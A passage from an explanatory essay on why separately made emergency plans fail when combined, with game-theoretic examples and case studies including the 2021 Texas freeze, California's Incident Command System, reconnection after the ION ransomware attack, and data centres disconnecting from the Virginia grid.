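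Weakest-effort dangers can still leave gaps, for a different reason. Suppose each metre of wall costs every landowner 2 and is worth 5 to each of them if all ten sections have it. Two metres would be better for everyone than one. But if the other nine sections are one metre high, a second metre on the tenth costs 2 and protects nobody, so they all stay at one metre. As with the two radio systems, the landowners need confidence in each other more than a reward. Confidence would not be enough for sandbags, which can be like the drill that none of the ten organisations would pay for, because a landowner who sends a load bears its whole cost and gets only a tenth of the benefit.

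A list of plans can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know which kind of danger it covers. A flood wall with nine tall sections and one low one might look 90% complete, but the land behind it floods almost as easily as if all ten sections were low.

### When a neighbour's carelessness spoils a precaution

In 2003 Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a related problem, which they called interdependent security. In their main example, an airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. This makes an airline's own precautions worth less when other airlines take none.

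Suppose two firms have linked computer systems, and a successful attack costs a firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of suffering an attack directly, and a separate 20% chance of passing one to its partner. Protection costs 18 and stops direct attacks, but not those that arrive over the link. A second attack on the same firm adds no further loss. Each cell gives firm A's expected cost, then firm B's, then the total.

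| | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 18 + 18 = 36 | 38 + 20 = 58 |
| A does not | 20 + 38 = 58 | 36 + 36 = 72 |

If B protects itself, protection saves A 20 and is worth its price of 18. If B doesn't, protection saves A only 16, because sometimes when it stops an attack, another comes through B anyway. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms protect themselves, at a total cost of 36, and one in which neither does, at a total cost of 72.

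If both firms ignored the link, each would compare the price of 18 with 20 and buy protection, which is the joint optimum. A firm that then learned its partner was careless would have good reason to stop buying it. A believable promise of protection from the partner would remove that reason, because at this price each firm wants to protect itself as long as the other does.

If protection costs 22, promises no longer help, because each firm would pay more than the 20 it can save. Neither buys protection, even if it is certain that the other will. The two firms together would still do best if both bought it, at a total cost of 44. Only a rule or a payment would get them to do so, because part of the benefit of each firm's protection goes to the other.

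### Not knowing how much effort is enough

Sometimes a group can avoid a disaster only if its total effort reaches a threshold that nobody knows exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation, using 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15.

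In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked it at random from a range centred on 150, after the players had bought their chips. The players knew the range. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these figures, which were not binding.

In theory, players stop buying enough chips to be safe once the range of possible thresholds exceeds a certain width. Suppose the group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe wherever in the range the threshold falls. A player who drops one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, dropping the chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, which is an expected loss of €1.50, so the player buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player drops it. The gain equals the expected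 loss when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

| Threshold | Results of the ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 reduced its risk by 7% | 18% |

The failures were expensive. With a threshold between 140 and 160, ten players who each bought 16 chips would each have gone home with €32, including €20 that they could not spend on chips. If nobody had bought any, each would have had €16. Players contributed more than the zero that the theory predicts beyond the dividing line, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap, but not enough to reach the threshold.

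This is fairly strong evidence for the dividing line, but weaker evidence for exact success rates, because each version had only ten groups. It also suggests that publishing targets and pledges is not enough to close a gap, since every group had both. Better forecasts might not help either, unless they bring the uncertainty below the line. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid the loss. But the line depends on the stakes. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 32 chips, and in theory groups facing a threshold between 140 and 160 could have succeeded.

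### Texas in February 2021

Much of the electricity in Texas comes from gas, and many of the facilities that produce and process the gas need electricity. In February 2021 a severe freeze hit both. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. It found that for more than two days, the main Texas grid was short an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity, nearly half of its record winter demand. Grid operators in Texas and the surrounding region kept the system from collapsing by ordering 23,418 megawatts of controlled power cuts, the largest in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died during the freeze, most from causes connected to the outages.

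FERC and NERC found that the planned cuts also switched off gas facilities critical for supplying power stations. Losing that gas could reduce the electricity supply further, which could then reduce the gas supply again. This resembles the town where the water company's plan stopped the hospital's generator, except that here the cuts could harm the grid whose operators ordered them.

Generation was already short when operators began the cuts, so the loop did not start the crisis. Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports that the inquiry ranked frozen equipment and other failures at power stations as the top cause, followed by those at gas wells and processing plants. The power cuts could account for some of the trouble at the gas plants, but keeping all the plants connected would not have fixed the frozen equipment.

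It would still have been worth keeping the important gas plants on. Utilities can spare critical customers, such as hospitals, when they choose which circuits to cut, but to spare a gas plant, a utility has to know that power stations depend on it. The plant's owner is well placed to know where its gas goes, and the utility knows which circuits it plans to cut, so either could have raised the issue. If each left it to the other, this was a volunteer's dilemma with two players. If neither realised that a circuit on the list fed a gas plant, they were isolated planners. There may also have been an externality, because an owner who loses power loses gas sales but doesn't bear the cost of the blackouts that follow. All three explanations are compatible with the cuts hitting critical plants, and each calls for a different remedy. Sparing a plant also means that the utility must cut off another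 customer instead.

The threat that cold weather posed to both the electricity and gas systems was foreseeable. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) notes that the February 2021 event was the fourth in ten years in which cold had endangered the reliability of the US grid, and that gas facilities had also failed in February 2011. According to Utility Dive (2021), 57% of the generating units affected in 2021 were gas-fired, and their main problem was getting fuel.

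Interdependent security offers one explanation for why the owners had not prepared better. Protecting a power station against the cold is worth less if its gas supply will fail anyway, and the same is true of a gas well that may lose its electricity. But Fox Weather also reports that most of the equipment that failed was rated for the temperatures it met. Some owners may therefore have believed that they were already protected. If so, they would have needed to test their own equipment in the cold to discover the problem, because neither better incentives nor a list of everyone else's plans would have revealed it.

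## Incompatible protocols

Plans that together cover every danger can still fail when the organisations behind them have to act together. Organisations choose protocols to suit their own work, often long before they know whom they will have to work with in an emergency. Changing a protocol later to match another organisation's makes it less suited to that work.

Suppose two companies own opposite ends of a gas pipeline, and each must decide how fast its emergency valve closes after a leak. A slow valve suits one company's equipment and a fast valve suits the other's, but if the valves close at different speeds, pressure surges damage both ends of the pipe.

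### How closely plans should match

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied this trade-off for two divisions of one company, and their formula works for the valves too. Planner *i* chooses a setting *dᵢ* and loses

(*dᵢ* − *tᵢ*)² + *k*(*dᵢ* − *dⱼ*)²

where *tᵢ* is the setting that suits planner *i*'s own conditions best, *dⱼ* is the other planner's setting and *k* is the importance of matching. The first term is the cost of a poor local fit, and the second is the cost of a mismatch. Let the slow company's ideal be 0, the fast company's ideal be 1, and *k* be 1. In this simple version, each company cares only about its own loss.

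If each company ignores the other, it chooses its own ideal setting. The settings differ by 1, so each company loses 0 + 1² = 1, and the total loss is 2.

If each company knows what the other will do, its best setting is

*dᵢ* = (*tᵢ* + *k* × *dⱼ*) / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, each company's best setting is halfway between its own ideal and the other's setting, so *d₁* = *d₂*/2 and *d₂* = (1 + *d₁*)/2. Both equations hold only when *d₁* = 1/3 and *d₂* = 2/3. Each company loses (1/3)² for the poor local fit and (1/3)² for the mismatch, so their combined loss is 4/9, or about 0.44.

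The joint optimum minimises the sum of the two losses. A mismatch counts twice in that sum because it hurts both companies, so 2*k* replaces *k* in the formula for the best setting. The best settings are then 2/5 and 3/5. Each company loses (2/5)² + (1/5)² = 1/5, and the total is 0.40.

| | Slow company | Fast company | Difference | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated plans | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
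| Equilibrium plans | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| Joint optimum | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.40 |
| Identical settings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |

Almost all of the avoidable loss comes from each company ignoring the other's plan. Plans made in isolation lose 1.60 more than the joint optimum, and 1.56 of that disappears once the companies take account of each other. The remaining 0.04 comes from each company pursuing its own interest. Identical settings do slightly worse than the equilibrium the companies reach when they take account of each other.

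The pattern holds for other values of *k*. The equilibrium loss exceeds the loss at the joint optimum by a fraction *k*/(1 + 2*k*)², which is at most one eighth. The loss from isolated plans is 2*k*, which grows without limit as *k* increases.

Reading each other's old plans may not be enough, though. Suppose *k* is 10 and both companies revise at the same time, each in reply to the other's old setting. The slow company moves to 0.91 and the fast one to 0.09. They have almost swapped settings, and they lose about 15 in total, compared with 20 under the isolated plans. If only one had revised, the total would have fallen below 1.

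### What the small cost of selfishness depends on

Selfish choices do little harm here because the two companies share the whole cost of the mismatch equally. Suppose instead that surges damage only the fast company's end, and do twice as much damage there. The slow company then stays at 0, the fast one moves to 1/3, and the total is 0.67, although 0.40 is still achievable.

Harm to outsiders matters more. Suppose people living along the pipe lose eight times the square of the difference between the companies' choices. Those choices stay the same, because neither company counts that loss, but the total loss for everyone rises to 1.33, nearly three times the lowest achievable total of 0.48. The settings that tell a data centre when to leave the grid may be closer to this case, since other users of the grid can also be harmed.

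The model also assumes that each company knows the other's ideal. Alonso and colleagues drop that assumption and find that each planner has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ideals vary around an average of 0, each planner knows only its own, and *k* is 1. A planner whose ideal is 1 would like the other to believe its ideal is 3, because the other will on average move only a third of the way towards the figure it believes. If a headquarters made both decisions, the planner would like it to believe the ideal is 1.5. Everyone can work this out, so nobody believes precise claims, and the planners can convey only a rough range for their ideals.

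When matching matters more, planners exaggerate less to each other because each listens more. At *k* = 10, the planner would like the other to believe 2.1. But it exaggerates more to headquarters (1.9 instead of 1.5) because headquarters now gives less weight to local conditions. Alonso and colleagues conclude that two similar divisions can do better deciding for themselves, even when matching is extremely important, provided their managers care enough about each other's results. Managers of separate firms probably care much less about each other's results than that.

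Finally, the model depends on compromise being possible. Valve speeds can move closer together gradually, and each step reduces the damage. But two radios on neighbouring frequencies may be as unable to communicate as two on distant ones.

### When each side prefers its own standard

Suppose a port and a railway must each choose a format for emergency messages about dangerous cargo. Both want to share a format, but each has already built its software around a different one. Each cell lists the port's result, then the railway's, then the total.

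| | Railway uses port's format | Railway uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| Port uses its own | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Port uses railway's format | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

When the port and the railway plan separately, each uses its own format and their payoffs total 2. If they use the same format, the total is 5, and either choice of shared format is an equilibrium. Unlike the fire and ambulance services choosing radios, the port and the railway disagree about which shared option is better, so confidence alone isn't enough for them to choose one.

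If they know about each other but have no agreement, both might leave the choice to chance. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each keeps its own format with probability 3/4. Their formats then match only 37.5% of the time, and the expected total is 3.

In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that firms can get stuck on an old standard, much as the two emergency services did. Talking solves this when every firm wants to switch, but it can make switching less likely when the firms disagree. In 1988 Farrell and Saloner modelled a standards committee as a contest in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in. Such committees reach a common standard more often than firms that act and hope others follow, but they take longer.

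The example of the port and the railway shows why talks can stall. In each round, each side either insists on its own format or gives in. If both insist, each loses 0.1 from the delay and they meet again. If both give in, they toss a coin to choose the format. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each gives in about 9.5% of the time, so the talks stall for 4.5 rounds on average. After the losses from delay, each side ends up with about 2.05 on average, compared with the 2 it could have had by accepting the other's format at the first meeting.

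Reducing the waste from each stalled round doesn't reduce the total. If a stalled round wastes 0.01, the talks stall for about 50 rounds and waste slightly more overall. This is a particular problem for response plans, because organisations usually negotiate protocols in quiet periods, when another month's delay does the negotiators almost no harm. The people who would suffer if an incident came during that month rarely take part in the talks.

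### Words that fit local work

Vocabulary can be a standard that nobody remembers choosing. People who work together develop short, precise words for the things they deal with every day, and these words may mean little to anyone else. Alonso and colleagues summarise a 2007 model of this by Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat, in which an organisation can adopt a common technical language, which helps its units coordinate, or several specialised ones, which suit each unit's own work better.

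In a much simpler example, a forest fire service and a city fire service each use two radio codes for three kinds of incident.

| | Grass fire | House fire | Chemical spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest service's calls | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| City service's calls | 10% | 70% | 20% |

One code has to cover two kinds of incident, and a crew that hears it loses ten minutes finding out which kind it is. The forest service therefore gives grass fires their own code, and the city service does the same for house fires. Each service's crews then hear the ambiguous code on 30% of their calls, so they lose an average of three minutes per call.

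If both services used the forest service's codes, the city service would hear the ambiguous code on 90% of its calls and lose an average of nine minutes per call. If they keep separate codes, a call that involves both services takes 30 minutes longer because somebody has to translate. When a share *s* of each service's calls involves both, separate codes delay calls by an average of 3 + 30*s* minutes. Common codes delay the forest service's calls by an average of 3 minutes and the city's by 9, which averages 6 across the two services. Common codes are therefore better for the two services together if *s* is above 10%, but better for the city only if *s* is above 20%. Between those figures, the city would refuse a change that would help the two services overall, unless the forest service offered it something in return.

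Below 10%, separate vocabularies are better, at least if every minute matters equally. But a service that looks only at how often joint incidents happen will underrate a common vocabulary if delay does the most harm in those incidents.

In 2003 the economists Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer published an experiment on what happens when people with different private vocabularies have to work together. Each pair of participants acted as a small firm, with one as manager and the other as employee. Both had the same sixteen photographs of office scenes. The manager saw eight of them in a particular order and had to describe them so that the employee could pick them out in that order as quickly as possible. Over twenty rounds the pairs invented their own shorthand and became several times faster.

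The experimenters then merged the firms, so that a manager also had to direct an employee who had learned a different pair's shorthand, and performance fell. Participants had overestimated how well the merged firms would do and tended to blame the people from the other firm instead of the mismatch between the two shorthands.

Sorting photographs is very different from fighting a fire, but the experiment isolates one cause well. Everybody gained from speed, so differing goals did not cause the merged firms to slow down. The overestimates also suggest that organisations may not foresee the problem, even when they know they will have to work together.

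### The California fires and a common command system

In southern California in 1970, fires burned more than 500,000 acres in 13 days, destroyed more than 700 homes and killed 16 people, according to FIRESCOPE's 1988 progress report, *Past, Current and Future Directions*. FIRESCOPE is the joint programme that fire agencies set up after the fires. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System* reports that the agencies at the time used different terms and command structures, had incompatible radio systems and unclear lines of authority, and did hardly any coordinated planning with each other.

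The last of these sounds like isolated planning. But the Forest Service considers unclear objectives probably the worst problem, and a common vocabulary does not give a commander a clear objective. Neither account separates the damage that poor fit caused from the damage the fires would have done anyway.

Congress chartered the FIRESCOPE programme in 1972 and directed the Forest Service to help the southern Californian agencies. The original partners included two state agencies, the Los Angeles city fire department and three county departments. They built the Incident Command System, which gives everyone at an incident the same command structure and terms. They also built a second system for sharing resources between incidents.

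The Forest Service describes the command system as an entirely new design. In the standards game, a new design means that no agency has to adopt another's standard, though all of them must pay to switch. Federal money reduced that cost. The Forest Service spent $5 million of research funds on the design between 1972 and 1977, and the federal government allocated another $2.4 million for the first stage of implementation.

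According to FIRESCOPE (1981), the programme's board members signed a commitment in 1978 to implement the command system. A joint commitment helps when each agency fears switching alone. The following year the board approved a plan to put synthesizer radios in key vehicles. These radios can tune to many frequencies, so a crew can keep its own channel and still talk on its neighbour's. Agencies then have less reason to dispute which frequency should be standard, because none has to give up the one it prefers.

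The partners had fully implemented the command system by 1982, twelve years after the fires. Funding ended that year with about 60% of the wider programme complete. Some of the delay was surely useful, since the design needed years of field-testing, but it also shows that removing a mismatch can take years after it is recognised.

The national agencies changed over soon afterwards. In an oral history, H. R. Smith recalled that a "fire boss" became an incident commander and a "line boss" became an operations chief. The jobs stayed much the same, but the new names were more consistent with those that states and rural fire departments used. Agencies also lacked common qualification standards, which the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System* lists among the biggest obstacles. If two agencies use the same job title for people with very different training, the shared title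 could mislead a commander more than an unfamiliar one would.

### Deciding when to reconnect to ION

After a cyber-attack on a shared supplier, its clients can likewise set their own conditions or agree on common ones. At the end of January 2023, ransomware hit ION Cleared Derivatives, whose software banks and brokers use to execute and process trades in futures and similar contracts. The attack affected 42 clients, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and forced some banks and brokers to process certain trades by hand, according to Bloomberg (2023). It also disrupted some firms' reporting to the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, which was still catching up on an important weekly report more than a month later (CFTC, 2023). ION operated in a concentrated market, as Adeney and colleagues note, so its clients probably had few other suppliers.

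Each client had to decide when it was safe to reconnect, because doing so too early could spread the attack and waiting too long prolonged the manual work. ION began to bring clients back on the night of 6 February (Robertson, 2023, *ION brings clients back online after ransomware attack*). The security firm CrowdStrike had been helping to test the systems. One broker, StoneX, told its own clients that it expected a newly built system and would "push ION on their remediation plan".

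There is little public evidence on whether the 42 clients set different conditions for reconnecting, but they had reasons to. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* (2025) notes that a client with robust long-term workarounds is under less pressure to reconnect quickly, and that larger firms with heavy regulatory duties may need assurance from an outside security company. Clients' ideal conditions therefore probably differ, as those of the two pipeline companies did.

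A supplier that must satisfy every client separately could take a long time to recover. Suppose its security team needs half a day to answer each client's questions. With 42 clients, the last one waits 21 working days. If the team instead spends three days on a single statement that answers most of the questions, and then an hour on each client's remaining ones, the last client waits just over eight working days. Each extra question also delays every client further back in the queue, and the client that asks it doesn't compensate them for the wait. But a demanding client may find a remaining infection that would have harmed the others, so its questions can help other clients as well as delay them.

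A common framework already existed when the attack happened. SIFMA, the main trade association for American securities firms, dates the first version to 2020 in its *Financial Services Sector Reconnection Framework* (2025). The US Treasury and more than thirty financial firms endorsed that version. It dealt with what the sector expected of the largest global institutions after an attack, whereas ION was a supplier. SIFMA revised the framework in November 2023 in response to broader concerns about suppliers, but does not name ION as the reason.

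SIFMA's *Reconnection Framework* (2023) sets out five phases for a firm that has been attacked: assessing the damage, repairing its systems, assuring others that the systems are safe, reconnecting, and recovering full service. Each phase has a stated outcome, so everybody can tell how far the firm has got. In the assurance phase, the person accountable for the firm's security signs an attestation, a statement of what happened and what the firm has done about it. Clients can use this one document to decide whether to reconnect.

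A single attestation saves effort, but it can give every client the same wrong information. If the supplier has missed part of the infection, 42 clients who rely on its attestation may all reconnect to unsafe systems. Their checks would share a common cause of failure, like the response plans that all used the same flood map. The 2025 version relies less on one document. It notes that many clients will want a live conversation with the supplier before they decide, and that for some the signed attestation is a formality by then. Each firm decides according to its own business and tolerance for risk.

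The valve model roughly supports SIFMA's combination of common steps and documents with some room for each client's own conditions. But the model can't show whether SIFMA has left too much room or too little, because nobody has published figures for what the differences between clients cost.

The framework also addresses who reconnects first. A client that goes first takes a risk, and the others learn from what happens to it, so each might prefer to wait. This resembles the problem of the five towns and the siren. SIFMA recommends that the supplier decide in advance which partners have priority, reconnect with them first and exchange low-value test transactions, ideally on a test system and then outside business hours. A selected partner can still refuse, but the clients no longer have to guess who should go first.

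The 2025 version of the framework also lists separately three things that "disconnecting" can mean: switching off the systems that exchange data, removing the other firm's access to them, or leaving everything in place and agreeing to send nothing. Without this distinction, two firms could each report that they had disconnected from a supplier but have taken quite different risks.

Even shared frameworks can be inconsistent with one another. The UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body, based its framework on SIFMA's, and the two are now closely aligned. The G7 Cyber Expert Group wrote its guidance partly because inconsistent frameworks could make an incident worse. In July 2026 it added the *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex*, which sets out the phases in more detail and draws on the British and American work.

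Neither the SIFMA framework nor the G7 annex is binding. They give clients a shared list of steps, which should help when clients' conditions differ only because each wrote its own. They do less to stop a client from adding checks that it knows will hold up everyone else, because others still bear the consequences of the delay.

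## Data centres that left the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV power line in northern Virginia led data centres to move about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand to their own backup supply almost at once. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, found that the data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of this load, and that the grid's operators had not anticipated the loss. Those controls followed their owners' plans, which were separate from the utility's plan for the line's equipment.

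### What each side's plan was for

When a short circuit or similar failure, called a fault, occurs on a power line, circuit breakers at both ends open within a few hundredths of a second. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning flash or a branch that touches a wire and falls away, so the breakers soon close again automatically. If the fault is still there, they open again and close again later. After a set number of attempts, they stay open until somebody repairs the line. This plan restores most lines without a crew.

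Each failed attempt briefly reconnects the short circuit, which draws so much current that the voltage drops across the surrounding area. A dip lasting a twentieth of a second can crash a computer, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which instantly supply power from batteries or a flywheel. After a single dip, a battery system normally returns its load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Flywheel systems start a diesel engine straight away, and somebody usually has to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

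Many data centres also count voltage dips. NERC found that three dips within one minute typically trigger a switch to backup power. The data centre then stays on backup power until somebody reconnects it manually. Batteries last only long enough to start a generator, so owners have good reason not to keep relying on them while the grid looks unstable.

### How the two plans combined

In July 2024 a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed and caused a permanent fault. The utility had set the breakers at each end of the line to try three times to reconnect it. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, but the later ones didn't, so the initial fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

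The last column of this table, calculated from NERC's timings, shows the reading of a counter that covers the previous 60 seconds.

| Seconds after the fault | Cause of the dip | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrester fails | 1 |
| 0.5 | Both ends reclose | 2 |
| 15.9 | End A recloses | 3 |
| 21.3 | End B recloses | 4 |
| 76.2 | End A recloses | 2 |
| 81.7 | End B recloses | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load, 84% of the total loss, left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters.

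Either side could probably have prevented this part of the loss alone. A counter that needed five dips would never have triggered, although one that needed four would have triggered only five seconds later. If the utility had instead delayed every attempt after the first pair by 45 seconds, no minute would have contained more than two dips. The margin would have been less than half a second, so a real scheme would need longer waits, and the utility would have to accept that lines not restored by the first attempt would return more slowly.

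### Why losing demand is a problem

Grid operators have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, which leaves too little supply. When demand suddenly drops, supply exceeds it. For the first few seconds, turbines keep driving the generators almost as hard as before, but less electrical load resists the generators, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises.

Voltage rises for a different reason. Heavy power flows lower the voltage along the lines, so utilities connect capacitor banks to raise it. When the demand disappears, the lines lose less voltage but the capacitors keep raising it.

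In July 2024 the grid's frequency rose from its standard 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither reached a dangerous level, but warned that the risk would grow as more data centres connected. It also pointed out that a large load can cause trouble if it reconnects faster than power stations can increase their output.

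### The losses of 2025 and 2026

About 1,500 MW left the same area again on 17 February 2025, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, and Dominion is the utility in northern Virginia. The biggest loss came on 22 July 2026. Early reports put it at about 3,000 MW, but PJM and Dominion later settled on roughly 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on PJM's grid at the time.

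*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account alongside Dominion's preliminary findings. At 07:56 a conductor pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The breakers cleared the fault correctly and reclosed at once, then tried to reclose again about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the line first opened. Those intervals match the ones from 2024 to within a second, so at least one line among the data centres was still following the same schedule eighteen months after NERC published its review.

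Dominion logged the first loss, of 2,970 MW, 24 seconds after the line opened and just after the fourth dip. The timing fits counters set to trigger after three or four dips, though Dominion doesn't mention counters in its findings. Losing that load raised the voltage, and the high voltage led other data centres, which would otherwise have stayed, to leave too. Dominion put this second loss at 1,099 MW.

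The frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, about twice as far from 60 Hz as in 2024. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. NERC's standard allows 30. Capacitor banks disconnected, some automatically and some on operators' orders. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

PJM's descriptions of the danger have become more alarming. In August it reported no significant effect on reliability. In September a PJM director called this way of operating "unsustainable" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). By November PJM was asking its regulator for new rules and describing the events as "serious threats". The November wording may reflect a better understanding of what happened, but it also helped PJM's case for the rules.

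### Too sensitive, or never coordinated?

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and left too early during a fault that the grid had handled normally. If he is right, the owners should change the data centres' settings.

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, the engineer Shalin Savalia argues instead that the problem in the 2024 event was two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. He wants data centres to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and to choose settings that take account of the utility's reclosing sequence. He wants utilities to publish that sequence so that data centres can plan around it.

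Each diagnosis is somewhat convenient for the person offering it. Bernabeu works for the grid operator. Savalia designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, though he writes in a personal capacity and asks more of data centres than of utilities.

For 2024, the evidence favours Savalia's diagnosis. A trigger of three dips was a poor choice on this grid because one broken line could cause six. It would be sensible on a grid where three dips usually meant that a blackout was coming. Bernabeu's diagnosis may fit the second wave of July 2026 better, since high voltage, not a count of dips, set it off.

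The two diagnoses also correspond roughly to the two causes of badly fitting plans. Owners who had never seen a reclosing schedule were planning in isolation, and NERC's review could have helped them. But by July 2026 the review had been public for a year and a half, and the loss that month was more than twice as large as the earlier one, so ignorance alone is a weak explanation. Growth in the number of data centres and the time needed to make changes explain part of the increase, and who pays for the changes may explain the rest.

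### Who pays for staying connected

Moving to backup power puts very little burden on a data centre, because it already owns the batteries and its computers keep running. Staying connected, which engineers call riding through, is a bigger burden. The main burdens, according to POWER Magazine, are letting a disturbance reach further into the building, sharing settings with grid planners, installing fault recorders, and testing the site by moving the voltage 10% up and down while the computers are running. Some equipment needs new software from its manufacturer, some needs a redesign that takes years, and some can't ride through at all.

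Most of the benefit of changing the settings goes to other people. Power stations don't have to cut their output suddenly, and everyone else on the grid faces less risk of damage or a blackout. Because of this externality, an owner who fully understood the problem might still leave the settings unchanged.

Savalia gives owners two reasons to avoid disconnecting suddenly. He warns that every large loss of demand strengthens the political case against data centres. This is unlikely to persuade an individual owner, because the whole industry shares the benefit of a better reputation. He argues more convincingly that grid operators may offer faster connections to sites that agree to reduce their demand on request, and have little reason to trust a site that leaves without warning.

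Planners can also discourage secrecy. Guidance from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners who don't know a site's settings to assume that it will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and stay off for the rest of the simulated event. An owner whose equipment does better can prove it and get a more favourable assessment. This encourages owners to reveal their settings more than to improve them.

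### New rules up to December 2026

In September 2025, NERC issued an alert that urged the industry to take specific steps, and on 1 May 2026 it issued a non-binding guideline. Three days later it issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the alert set out seven actions that organisations registered with NERC had to implement, and gave them until 3 August to respond. But data centres were not registered with NERC, so the alert applied to the utilities and grid operators around them and could not directly change the settings that had caused the losses.

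On 16 July, FERC, the federal regulator, ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The largest loss happened six days later. The drafts NERC (2026) published in August cover how data centres connect, what data they supply to planners, and how they communicate with operators and coordinate their protection equipment with the grid's. The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, and that NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve them. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

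NERC's first set of standards does not specify which disturbances a data centre must ride through. PJM expects that requirement to follow in 2027. Henry explains in *Large Load Risk* that a NERC working group has proposed using ERCOT's rule as the starting point, with local changes where studies support them. ERCOT's rule took effect in August 2026, but it exempts many sites that were already running or had signed connection agreements by mid-November 2025.

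PJM proposed its own rules without waiting for NERC. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes PJM's filing of 16 November, which would require new sites of 50 MW or more to ride through specified disturbances from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had been following them. Including existing sites matters a great deal because about 10,000 MW of such load is already on PJM's grid, but it also places the cost of refitting on owners who built to earlier requirements.

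The rules differ on repeated dips. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion now requires data centres to ride through at least six reclosing attempts, while American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, requires at least two consecutive voltage excursions. A data centre that disconnects at the third dip could therefore meet American Electric Power's minimum but not Dominion's. The difference is reasonable if each number matches the utility's own reclosing practice. PJM's proposal, as Egan and Choi outlined it in September, specified the depth and duration of the dips a site must ride through, but not the number in a row. A rule without that number could fail to address the counters that caused most of the disconnections in 2024.

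### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

The plans in Virginia failed partly because the utility and the data centres had chosen their settings separately, whereas in Germany the danger came from a shared setting.

From the mid-2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, slightly above the European standard of 50 Hz. A high frequency means there is too much supply, so switching off some panels helps. The rule was harmless while there were few panels, but subsidies led households and farms to install far more. By 2011, roughly 10,000 MW could have disconnected together on a sunny day, while the European grid held enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3,000 MW.

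Suppose the grid had 2,000 MW too much supply when its frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Switching off 10,000 MW of solar panels would turn that surplus into a shortage of 8,000 MW within a fraction of a second, which could lead to widespread blackouts. This never happened, but the risk was serious enough for the German government to order a refit in July 2012. The refit covered about 315,000 installations and was estimated at the time to cost between €65 million and €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per installation. Electricity customers paid most of it through their bills, because the owners had followed the rules.

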